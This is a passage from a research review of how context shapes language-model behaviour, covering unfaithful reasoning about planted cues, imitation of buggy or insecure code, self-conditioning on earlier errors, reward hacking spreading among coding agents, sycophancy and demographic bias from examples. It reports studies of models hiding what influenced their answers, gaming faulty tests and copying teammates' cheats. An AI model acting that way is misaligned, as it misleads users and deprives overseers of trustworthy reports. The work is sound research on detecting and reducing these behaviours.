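Chua and Evans repeated the test with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. One of their cues was a black square that marked the correct option in every one of a series of easy example questions. The final question also had a black square, but often next to a wrong option. They looked only at cases where the square had changed the model's answer, and had another model judge whether the reasoning mentioned this influence. Repeating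 text that contained the cue didn't count.

When the square marking an option had changed their answer, the reasoning models mentioned it in only a minority of cases: 17% for Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35% for Gemini. The best of the other models mentioned it in 3%. In one case, the Gemini model wrote that its own calculation pointed to option A but that the user seemed to want the marked option, which is much more informative than an invented justification.

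The difference may come from training. Developers have usually trained ordinary chat models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. The reward model can't detect that a cue changed the answer, so it may penalize an honest admission as a mistake. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, and it gave higher scores to responses that didn't mention the cue. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers.

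*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers misleading hints more generally, in 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither place. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

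### A norm about the task

A shortcut is a norm because the examples imply a standard for answering, such as "choose the option with the black square", and the model applies it to the next question. But the standard covers only the task in the examples. A model can't use "always choose A" to decide how to write a poem or whether to correct a mistaken customer.

The experiments with planted cues and fixed answers can't show whether a model also picked up a disposition, because their test questions were of the same kind as the examples. If a model that had followed the black square also became more willing to accept a professor's wrong opinion in a prompt with no squares, that would suggest it had picked up a general tendency to defer to hints.

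## Mistakes and cheating picked up from earlier work in the context

A planted cue or a run of identical labels affects which answer a model chooses. Earlier work in the context can also affect the quality of the model's next work and whether it follows the rules while doing it.

At least three things could make a model do worse after seeing poor work. It may have lost the ability to do better, most simply because the context has become too long. It may have inferred a low standard and be working to it. Or, if the poor work is cheating, it may have learned that cheating is accepted. Changing one thing at a time helps to tell these apart:

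| Explanation | Change to the context | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ability lost to length | Replace poor work with good work of the same length | Performance stays low |
| Low standard | Ask explicitly for correct work | Performance recovers |
| Cheating is accepted | Keep the cheat, but mark it as rejected | Cheating falls |

### Buggy code

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how bugs in a prompt affect the code Codex writes. They took 30 programming problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, using errors that programmers often make, such as a count that is off by one. These solutions usually ran but gave a wrong answer. Each prompt contained three problems with solutions, either all correct or all buggy, followed by a new problem for Codex to solve. Automatic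 tests checked its solution.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after correct ones, and this gap grew with model size. Larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

Chen and colleagues called this misalignment rather than incompetence. They define a model as misaligned if it could produce the output the user would prefer, and could tell which output that was, but gives a different one. Codex's results with correct examples showed that it could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction.

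Length can't explain the gap, since both kinds of prompt had three solved problems. Codex had learned to predict code, and three buggy functions are much better evidence that the next one will have a bug than a comment asking for correct code is that correct code will follow. The weak effect of the instruction is therefore little evidence against the idea that Codex picked up a low standard from the examples. Unfamiliar bugs may instead have confused the model, though Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely because GitHub has plenty of bad code. Examples that were equally unusual but correct would have tested this.

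Coding agents now read whole repositories (a project's collected files) before adding to them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) applies a similar design to security, comparing versions of a repository that differ only in whether the related code is secure. It also measures a base rate to show whether secure code helps and whether insecure code hurts. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) likewise identifies imitation of insecure examples as one way an ordinary repository can mislead a model without an attacker.

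### A model's own mistakes

An agent that works for hours fills its context with its own output, including its errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple task. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

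Small error rates add up, of course. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a flawless run falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 95% after about 14. But the formula assumes that p stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns got worse as the task went on.

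To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total inherited from an earlier turn didn't count against the model. When all the past answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone hurt their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell in large and small models alike as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger size did not reduce this effect, which they call self-conditioning.

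Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text. The software also removed their reasoning after each turn, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier mistakes from making them less accurate. Deleting all but the most recent turns reduced this effect, but that only works for tasks like a running total, where the old turns don't matter.

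The model evidently still has the ability, because its performance recovers when the bad history is removed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports the same for multi-turn maths problems, where performance partly recovered once the model's past replies were removed. Removing replies also shortens the context, but *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found an effect beyond that of shortening alone. Acceptance can't explain this, because nobody had accepted or rejected the sums.

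The remaining explanation is that the model picks up a low standard, or something like it, from its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". The best test would be to tell the model that its earlier answers may be wrong and see whether it recovers. They ran a similar test, asking models to recheck the total on every turn. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the rechecking soon filled their context windows and accuracy collapsed.

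Models also repeat specific wrong answers from the context, which need not involve picking up a standard. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong answers to a question, presented as the models' own, and then asked the question again. On geometry problems, this reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. Seven small open models answered hard four-option science questions after a randomly chosen wrong option had appeared ten times. At least 75% of their wrong answers were that option, compared with the third expected if their errors were random. Being able to solve a problem beforehand gave models little protection against the effect.

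Small agents similarly tend to repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) attributes 83% of this effect to the presence of the call's exact text, and describing the failure without quoting the call removed most of the effect. In the running-total task, though, the total kept changing, so there was usually no old answer worth copying. Those models must have picked up a more general tendency to make mistakes.

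### Cheating among agents

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how work is graded in order to pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how it spreads. Vaid fixed their designs and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to suit particular tests and had to stop and report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the problem. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated.

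Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Live teammates produced these cheats, so some of the difference could come from some problems being easier to cheat on. But a single accepted cheat in a planted record also raised the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

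These agents hadn't lost any ability, since reporting the faulty test was always possible and most agents working alone behaved honestly. To find out whether acceptance was responsible, Vaid varied what the record said. The figures are for gpt-5.6-luna and come from several experiments, so small differences mean little:

| In the context | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 6% |
| No teammates, but a sentence saying that code that passes is accepted | 44% |
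| Accepted cheat, with that sentence | 96% |
| Same cheat, label removed, sentence kept | 88% |
| Cheat with neither label nor sentence | 64% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| Cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 | 34% |

Acceptance clearly increases cheating. The sentence produced a lot of cheating even without an example to copy. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 82% still cheated if the record had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

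But acceptance is only part of the explanation, because 64% cheated with no sign that the cheat had been accepted, and most agents copied a cheat even when an automatic label marked it as rejected. The cheat also showed them a method that worked, when every honest solution had failed. Vaid tested the effect of the method alone by giving single agents a working cheat with no author, and cheating rose only from 7% to 20%. That test may understate the method's importance, since agents were much less likely to copy cheats written by the experimenters than cheats written by other agents. A cleaner control would explain the method to every agent and vary only whether a teammate had used it.

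Failure itself may also encourage cheating. When six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. *Breaking Bad* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the model seeing others cheat. It used stories about tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. In a Qwen model working on faulty tests of the same kind, this activity built up before the model cheated. Artificially increasing the activity led to more cheating, and reducing it led to less.

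### Carry-over and networks

To test whether cheating would carry over, Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. On this problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But the first problem was still in the context, usually with the agent's own cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency mostly disappeared along with the examples, as self-conditioning does. Deleting only the agent's own cheat from the conversation would show how much of the carry-over came from it. Both problems also had faulty tests, so we can't tell whether these agents had become less honest about anything else.

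Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no code had an acceptance label. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents did post warnings, the final figure was only 12%. In the networks that worked on a different problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. One cheater can evidently lead many others to cheat, but whether this happens depends on the problem, and two problems are too few to show which features matter.

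Cheating rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse order among slightly older models. They trained small open models until they cheated, then gave other models the code these had written for different tasks as a reference. With ten references, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of submissions for one type of cheat and 18.6% for another. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17.4% and 12.1%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1% of both.

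A low cheating rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is honest. Most of the open models hardly ever cheated, but Hu and colleagues point out that some may not have understood the method or been able to use it. GPT-5.5 is capable enough, but after its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated in up to 29.5% of cases, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should spread along a chain of agents, each of which learns from the passing work of the one before. If only a small share of that work is cheating, each step multiplies the share by about

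R = kθ / u

where k is the number of references, θ is the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the probability that it solves the problem when none of them are. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 10%. If agents solve 40% of problems, R is 1.25 and cheating spreads. If they solve 80%, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. On hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R to be above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the shared code included comments justifying the cheat. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain, even though the agent that started the cheating had left after the first step.

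## Sycophancy passed on by examples

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth. In factual sycophancy, a model gives up a correct answer because the user doubts it. In an example from *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-13B-chat correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain, then switched to Chimborazo in Ecuador when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In opinion sycophancy, a model fits its answer to the user's views on a question without an agreed answer. For example, it might recommend tighter border controls to a conservative and an easier path to citizenship to a liberal when both ask the same neutral question about immigration.

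A prompt can make a model sycophantic in at least three ways. It can contain examples in which the assistant gives in to the user, as in the shop's five replies. It can contain a long history with one user, which reveals both the user's views and how the assistant has been treating them. Or it can contain a single assertion, such as "I think the answer is B". An assertion doesn't show the model how anyone answered, so a model giving in to one is weak evidence that examples transmit sycophancy.

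### Examples in which the assistant gives way

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave two small open models up to 20 examples of either evil, sycophancy, or hallucination (making up facts). For each trait, they had already found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates answers with the trait from answers without it. They measured the activity along this direction at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The higher it was, the more strongly the answer tended to express the trait.

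The examples had therefore changed something inside the model before it produced its first word. The model may have inferred a sycophantic character, or it may only have been preparing to continue a pattern. The examples were deliberately sycophantic, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary examples, like the shop's, have the same effect.

### Corrective examples

If examples can make a model more sycophantic, examples of an assistant correcting the user might make it less so. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, as a comparison for their own method, which edits a model's internal activity. They used prompts with three or eight examples. In the corrective examples, the user suggests a wrong answer, and the assistant reasons step by step and gives the right one. In a second set, which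 I will call agreement examples, the user suggests the right answer and the assistant agrees, again with reasoning.

Every test question came with a user's suggestion of a wrong option, and the sycophancy rate is the share of answers that chose it. These rates are averages over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Examples in the prompt | Claims about language tasks | Feedback | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
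| None | 57.5% | 75.2% | 17.9% |
| Three corrective | 56.4% | 51.9% | 18.0% |
| Eight corrective | 63.3% | 56.5% | 19.2% |
| Three agreement | 51.8% | 48.2% | 18.9% |
| Eight agreement | 54.7% | 40.6% | 16.0% |

Chen, Feng and colleagues report that examples reduced sycophancy by 13.4 points, but they describe that figure as an average of the largest reductions, so a developer who just adds some corrective examples should expect a smaller reduction. Compared with no examples, three corrective examples lowered the sycophancy rate by 8 points on average, and eight examples lowered it by 4 points. Almost all of the reduction came from the feedback questions. On the claims about language tasks, three corrective examples cut Gemma's rate from 74% to 44% but raised Llama's from 53% to 67%.

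The baseline is also uncertain. Without examples, Qwen chose the user's option on 81.9% of feedback questions in this comparison, but on 43.1% in the same paper's tests of another method with the intervention switched off. Its rate after three corrective examples was 44.0%, which is much lower than the first baseline but about the same as the second.

The earlier study by Chen, Huang and colleagues concluded that examples did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers asked a model a question, challenged its answer, and then asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B-chat kept 18.9% of its correct answers without examples and 18.7% with them. Contrary to the study's conclusion, Qwen-14B improved substantially. It kept 43.4% of its correct answers without examples and 76.8% with them, and its accuracy after the challenge rose from 38.0% to 54.1%.

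The study's other measure, how often the model admitted to a mistake after giving a correct answer, helps explain the conclusion. Qwen did this in about 93% of cases with examples, compared with 89% without them. It had apparently become better at keeping its answer while still apologising for it. The difference would matter to the shop's manager because an apology costs much less than a refund.

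The two studies therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. In both, the effect depended heavily on the model. They also applied different kinds of pressure. Users in the 2024 study objected after the model had answered, without proposing an alternative, while users in the 2026 study named a wrong option in the question itself. The 2026 summary figure also favours the best results. The number of examples might matter too, but the 2024 paper doesn't report it.

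Fine-tuning worked much better on Llama-2-13B-chat, which then kept 84.1% of its correct answers. In some of the training conversations, the assistant's first answer was wrong and it corrected itself, so a model could not have matched them all by always keeping its first answer. But in the 2026 corrective examples the user is always wrong, so they fit both the rule "reject whatever the user suggests" and the rule "give the right answer". The user was also always wrong in the test questions, so a model that had merely become contrary would have scored as honest.

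### When the user in every example is right

The agreement examples resemble the shop's replies more closely. The user is always right and the assistant always agrees, so the rule "agree with the user" fits every example. Yet the average sycophancy rate fell by 11 points with three examples and 13 with eight, more than with the corrective examples. If models readily picked up that rule, the rate should have risen. Among the 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples, the only increase was Gemma's on maths questions, from 20.0% to 28.6% after three examples.

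This is encouraging for the shop, but its replies open with "You're right" and explain afterwards, while the agreement examples show the assistant working through the question before it agrees. The models may have picked up the habit of checking from that reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the examples, but keeping the questions and answers, would show whether it protected the models from sycophancy. A second set of examples, with reasoning but no user opinion, would show whether the agreement had any effect.

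### A long history with one user

Most people never write a set of examples for a model, but their conversations with it accumulate. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with one that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. It kept each student's exchanges in a single conversation, which averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

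The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample. In another condition, the models received a memory profile, a summary of what the history revealed about the user, with an instruction to personalise the answer. The changes are in percentage points:

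| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The largest increases came with memory profiles, which are summaries rather than conversations, so imitation of earlier replies can't explain them. They could come from knowledge of the user or from the instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect may matter more than the user's context itself. The other models also didn't simply adopt the manner of GPT 4.1 Mini, which had written the assistant's side of every history. GPT 4.1 Mini was the most sycophantic of the five models without context, but reading its replies changed Claude's sycophancy by only 2 points.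 However, many of those replies were about coursework or code and probably contained little flattery to imitate.

The two models that reacted most to the histories also reacted to conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Jain and colleagues joined unrelated conversations, mostly about facts and writing tasks, to match the length of each history. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cause could be the length of the context or the assistant's obliging tone. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

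For opinion sycophancy, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini gave more agreeable explanations only when they could infer those views from the history. Ratings were roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the inference was accurate. This looks more like tailoring an answer to a known reader than copying an example.

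The histories are valuable because nobody wrote them to display sycophancy. Very little other evidence has this advantage, because the examples in *Persona Vectors* deliberately displayed the trait and the corrective examples displayed its opposite. The agreement examples come closest to testing unintended transmission, and they mostly reduced sycophancy. Researchers could test whether the assistant's side of a history transmits the trait by keeping the user's messages and replacing only the flattering replies with franker, equally helpful ones.

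### A single assertion by the user

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models need to revise their answers when the prompt contains new information, and that factual sycophancy is partly a misuse of this ability. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied who endorsed it.

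The models gave in to the user more often than to an unnamed third party, but they gave in to an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, far more often than to either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. A simple tendency to please the user would have led them to side with the user instead.

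To test whether the sycophancy depended on the prospect of the user's approval, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some cases that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect as when the user would see it, and separate checks confirmed that the models identified the audience correctly. Training for approval may still have created the habit, but the habit doesn't seem to depend on the user seeing the answer.

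Models that resist users also tend to resist good evidence. On a set of questions where half of the endorsements were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. System prompts warning against sycophancy reduced both rates, even though they mentioned only the user.

To see whether the two behaviours share machinery, the researchers removed weights from two small open models. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given way to a user, and estimated how removing each weight w would affect those answers:

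change in ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the sycophantic answer, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which it changes as w increases. A large positive score means that setting w to zero should make the answer less likely. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, the researchers set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it endorsed, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the answer's probability:

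| Claim in the prompt | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The intervention reduced Llama's response to correct information from reliable sources by 53%, but its response to users' false claims by only 35%. The result was better for Qwen, where the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original selection. Selecting for factual recall gave an overlap of about 1%.

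The removal had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on agreement with their moral views. Factual and opinion sycophancy may therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

It also left one kind of learning from examples nearly intact. Shapira and colleagues replaced the labels in classification tasks with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the models had to learn their meaning from eight or twelve examples. On film reviews, Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% and Qwen's from 62% to 68%, though each task had only 100 questions. Giving in to an assertion and learning from examples thus seem to rely on at least partly different weights. But learning what "foo" means is much simpler than learning a habit of agreement. The obvious next experiment is to show the altered models examples in which the assistant gives in, and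 test whether they still do the same.

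## Stereotypes and the demographic make-up of examples

When examples describe people, they can also pass on a way of treating different groups, which the person who chose them may never have considered. Suppose an employer takes sixteen old decisions from its files to show a model when to invite an applicant to an interview. Half are invitations and half are rejections. Here are four sets the employer could end up with:

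| Set | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Uneven | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Women only | None in the set | 8 of 16 |
| Stereotyped | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Every set has eight invitations, so a model's bias towards frequent labels can't explain any difference in the results. The women-only set changes who appears in the examples. The uneven set has as many men as women, but changes which labels each group receives. In the stereotyped set, men who applied for engineering jobs were invited and men who applied for nursing jobs were rejected, while the reverse was true for women. Every decision follows a stereotype, yet the totals are the same as in the balanced set, so an employer who checked only the totals would miss the pattern.

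### Measuring unequal treatment

Suppose the model then screens 100 men and 100 women, with these results:

| | Qualified, invited | Unqualified, invited | All invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% |
| Women | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35% |

The demographic parity difference, or parity gap for short, compares how often each group gets the good outcome:

|P(invited | man) − P(invited | woman)| = |0.50 − 0.35| = 0.15, or 15 points

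This measure doesn't account for qualifications. The equal opportunity difference covers only the people who deserve the good outcome, and is 80% minus 60% here, or 20 points. The equalized odds difference also compares the people who don't deserve it (20% and 10%) and takes the larger of the two gaps, again 20 points.

A model can have a parity gap without making unfair mistakes. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women were qualified, a screener that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of 20 points and an equalized odds difference of zero.

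We can also calculate a gap for the examples themselves. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calls it base rate parity. The gap is 50 points for the uneven set and zero for both the balanced and the stereotyped sets.

### Examples that follow or contradict a stereotype

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested models for stereotypes by asking them whom a pronoun refers to. It used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations, one mostly male and one mostly female according to US labour statistics. In half the sentences only one reading makes sense, as in "The carpenter thanked the nurse and paid her". The other half are ambiguous, as in "The carpenter saw the nurse as she was leaving". The model chooses one of the two occupations or "Unknown".

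The selection bias for an occupation is how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male, minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female. If a model picks "carpenter" in 70% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female pronoun, the bias is +40 points. For "nurse" it would probably be negative. Aggregate selection bias is the average of these figures over 40 occupations, ignoring their signs so that opposite biases don't cancel out.

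Without examples, the aggregate bias of Llama 3 8B, a small instruction-tuned model, was 27.8%. Most of it came from the ambiguous sentences, where it was 48.7%, compared with 7.3% in the clear ones. Sivakumar and colleagues then added between 20 and 100 examples. In the pro-stereotypical sets, all the sentences were clear and the right answers followed the stereotype (the nurse is "she"). In the anti-stereotypical sets, the answers contradicted it. The neutral sets mixed both kinds with ambiguous sentences whose right answer was "Unknown". These are the aggregate biases in percent:

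| Examples | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 26.3 |
| 40 | 30.8 | 25.4 | 20.6 |
| 60 | 30.2 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| 80 | 28.8 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| 100 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 18.3 |

The best comparison is between the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets, because they have the same format and length. The difference between them grew with each increase in the number of examples, from 2.8 points with 20 examples to 10.1 points with 100, so the direction of the stereotype affected the answers. Compared with no examples, 100 pro-stereotypical examples added only 2.8 points, while 100 anti-stereotypical ones removed 7.2.

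The neutral examples reduced bias about as much as the anti-stereotypical ones, although they contradicted the stereotype no more often than they followed it. The model may have learned from them to answer "Unknown" more readily, which removes bias from its answers about ambiguous sentences. This would also explain why its accuracy on clear sentences fell from 94.9% to 83.1% with 100 neutral examples, since "Unknown" is the wrong answer for those sentences.

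The lowest bias, 15.1%, came from a set of 100 anti-stereotypical examples, with more examples for the occupations the model was more biased about. A developer would have to measure the model's bias for each occupation before building such a set.

### Why the pattern across occupations survives

Sivakumar and colleagues also measured the model's bias without any question or instruction, by checking which occupation had the higher probability as a continuation. They then correlated this bias with the bias after prompting across the 40 occupations, where a correlation of 1 means that the two sets of figures lie on a straight line. The correlation was 0.98 without examples and between 0.90 and 0.97 with each set of examples above. It was still 0.91 with the reweighted examples, although these had nearly halved the aggregate bias.

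This is possible because a correlation measures whether the occupations keep their relative positions, and ignores the overall size of the biases. Here are four occupations with invented figures:

| | Carpenter | Guard | Clerk | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias before | +60 | +20 | −20 | −60 |
| After cutting each bias by a quarter | +45 | +15 | −15 | −45 |
| After moving each bias 10 points towards zero | +50 | +10 | −10 | −50 |

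Both changes reduce the average size from 40 to 30. The correlation with the original figures is exactly 1 in the second row and 0.99 in the third. The examples in the study similarly changed the size of Llama's bias more than its pattern across occupations, and carpenters remained far more male than nurses. But the correlation can't distinguish between examples that multiply a bias and examples that shift it by a fixed amount in the opposite direction, because it is almost the same in both cases.

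Instruction tuning had a similar effect. Mistral 7B's aggregate bias, measured without a question, was 40.9% in the base model and 34.1% in the tuned version, and the two versions' biases had a correlation of 0.99. The pattern was less stable for some other attributes. On a question-answering test, the correlation between a model's own bias and its bias after prompting was at least 0.98 for age, but as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

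A single sentence could reverse the gender pattern in some models, which a hundred examples had not done. When Sivakumar and colleagues put an explicit claim before the question, such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women", Llama's aggregate bias fell to 9.3% and the correlation became −0.47. Irrelevant claims, such as that most people are awake, had almost no effect. With a stronger claim about "all" flutists and drummers, the correlation also turned negative in Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon 40B.

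### Which labels each group receives

*DecodingTrust* used records from Adult, a dataset based on the US census, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The prompts contained 32 examples. Among the 200 people in the test, men and women were equally likely to be high earners, so a perfect model would have had no parity gap. These are the gaps in percentage points:

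| Examples | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 21 |
| Men and women equally often high earners | 3.3 | 10 |
| Men high earners 50 points more often | 2.6 | 11 |
| All men high earners, no women | 12 | 28 |

An imbalance of 50 points, as in the employer's uneven set, made almost no difference. The gap grew only when every man in the examples was a high earner and no woman was. Sex alone then predicted every label, so the model could use it as a shortcut.

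The labels in the most biased set widened GPT-3.5's gap by about 9 points compared with balanced examples. The gap was still smaller than it had been without examples, so someone who compared the biased set only with the zero-shot baseline would conclude that it had made GPT-3.5 fairer. Accuracy was also higher after the most biased examples than after the balanced ones, by 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4, so a developer who chose examples by accuracy could easily pick the set that led to the most discrimination.

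*DecodingTrust* also tried balanced examples on a different test set, in which the share of high earners was 50 points higher among men than among women. With 32 balanced examples, GPT-4's parity gap fell from 71 points to 30. A perfectly accurate model would have a gap of 50 points, so the parity gap alone doesn't show whether the answers became fairer. The drop in the equalized odds difference, from 95 points to 13, is better evidence that they did. Accuracy also fell, from 85.5% to 75%.

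### Who appears in the examples

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, recommend taking examples mainly from minority groups, which in the Adult data means women. In their tests with GPT-3.5 on this data, the parity gap was 22.3 points with no examples, 16.9 with a balanced set and 15.8 with a set of women, half of them high earners. Most of the improvement came from including examples, and replacing the men with women narrowed the gap by about one more point.

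A follow-up experiment isolated the effect of gender. Hu and colleagues took one set of women and one of men, each with equal numbers of high and low earners, and changed only the stated gender:

| Examples | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Women | 14.5 |
| The same women, described as men | 22.7 |
| Men | 20.3 |
| The same men, described as women | 16.8 |

The work histories and incomes were the same in each pair, so the stated gender must have caused the difference. The model also recognised more high-earning women after the original women's examples (62%) than after the men's examples (40%). For high-earning men, the figures were 74% and 66%. These results come from a single draw of examples, so differences of a few points could disappear with another.

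Hu and colleagues also gave everyone in a set the same income label. In the women's set, this widened the parity gap to 17.2 or 18.0 points, depending on the label. The paper is inconsistent about which result belongs to which label, so we can't tell from the experiment whether labelling every woman a high earner helps women.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, retested these strategies with 16 examples and GPT-4o-mini. They added a strategy called label flipping, which replaces unfavourable labels in the disadvantaged group with favourable ones. Their six tests cover income, reoffending by criminal defendants, and default on credit card debt. These are the parity gaps in percentage points:

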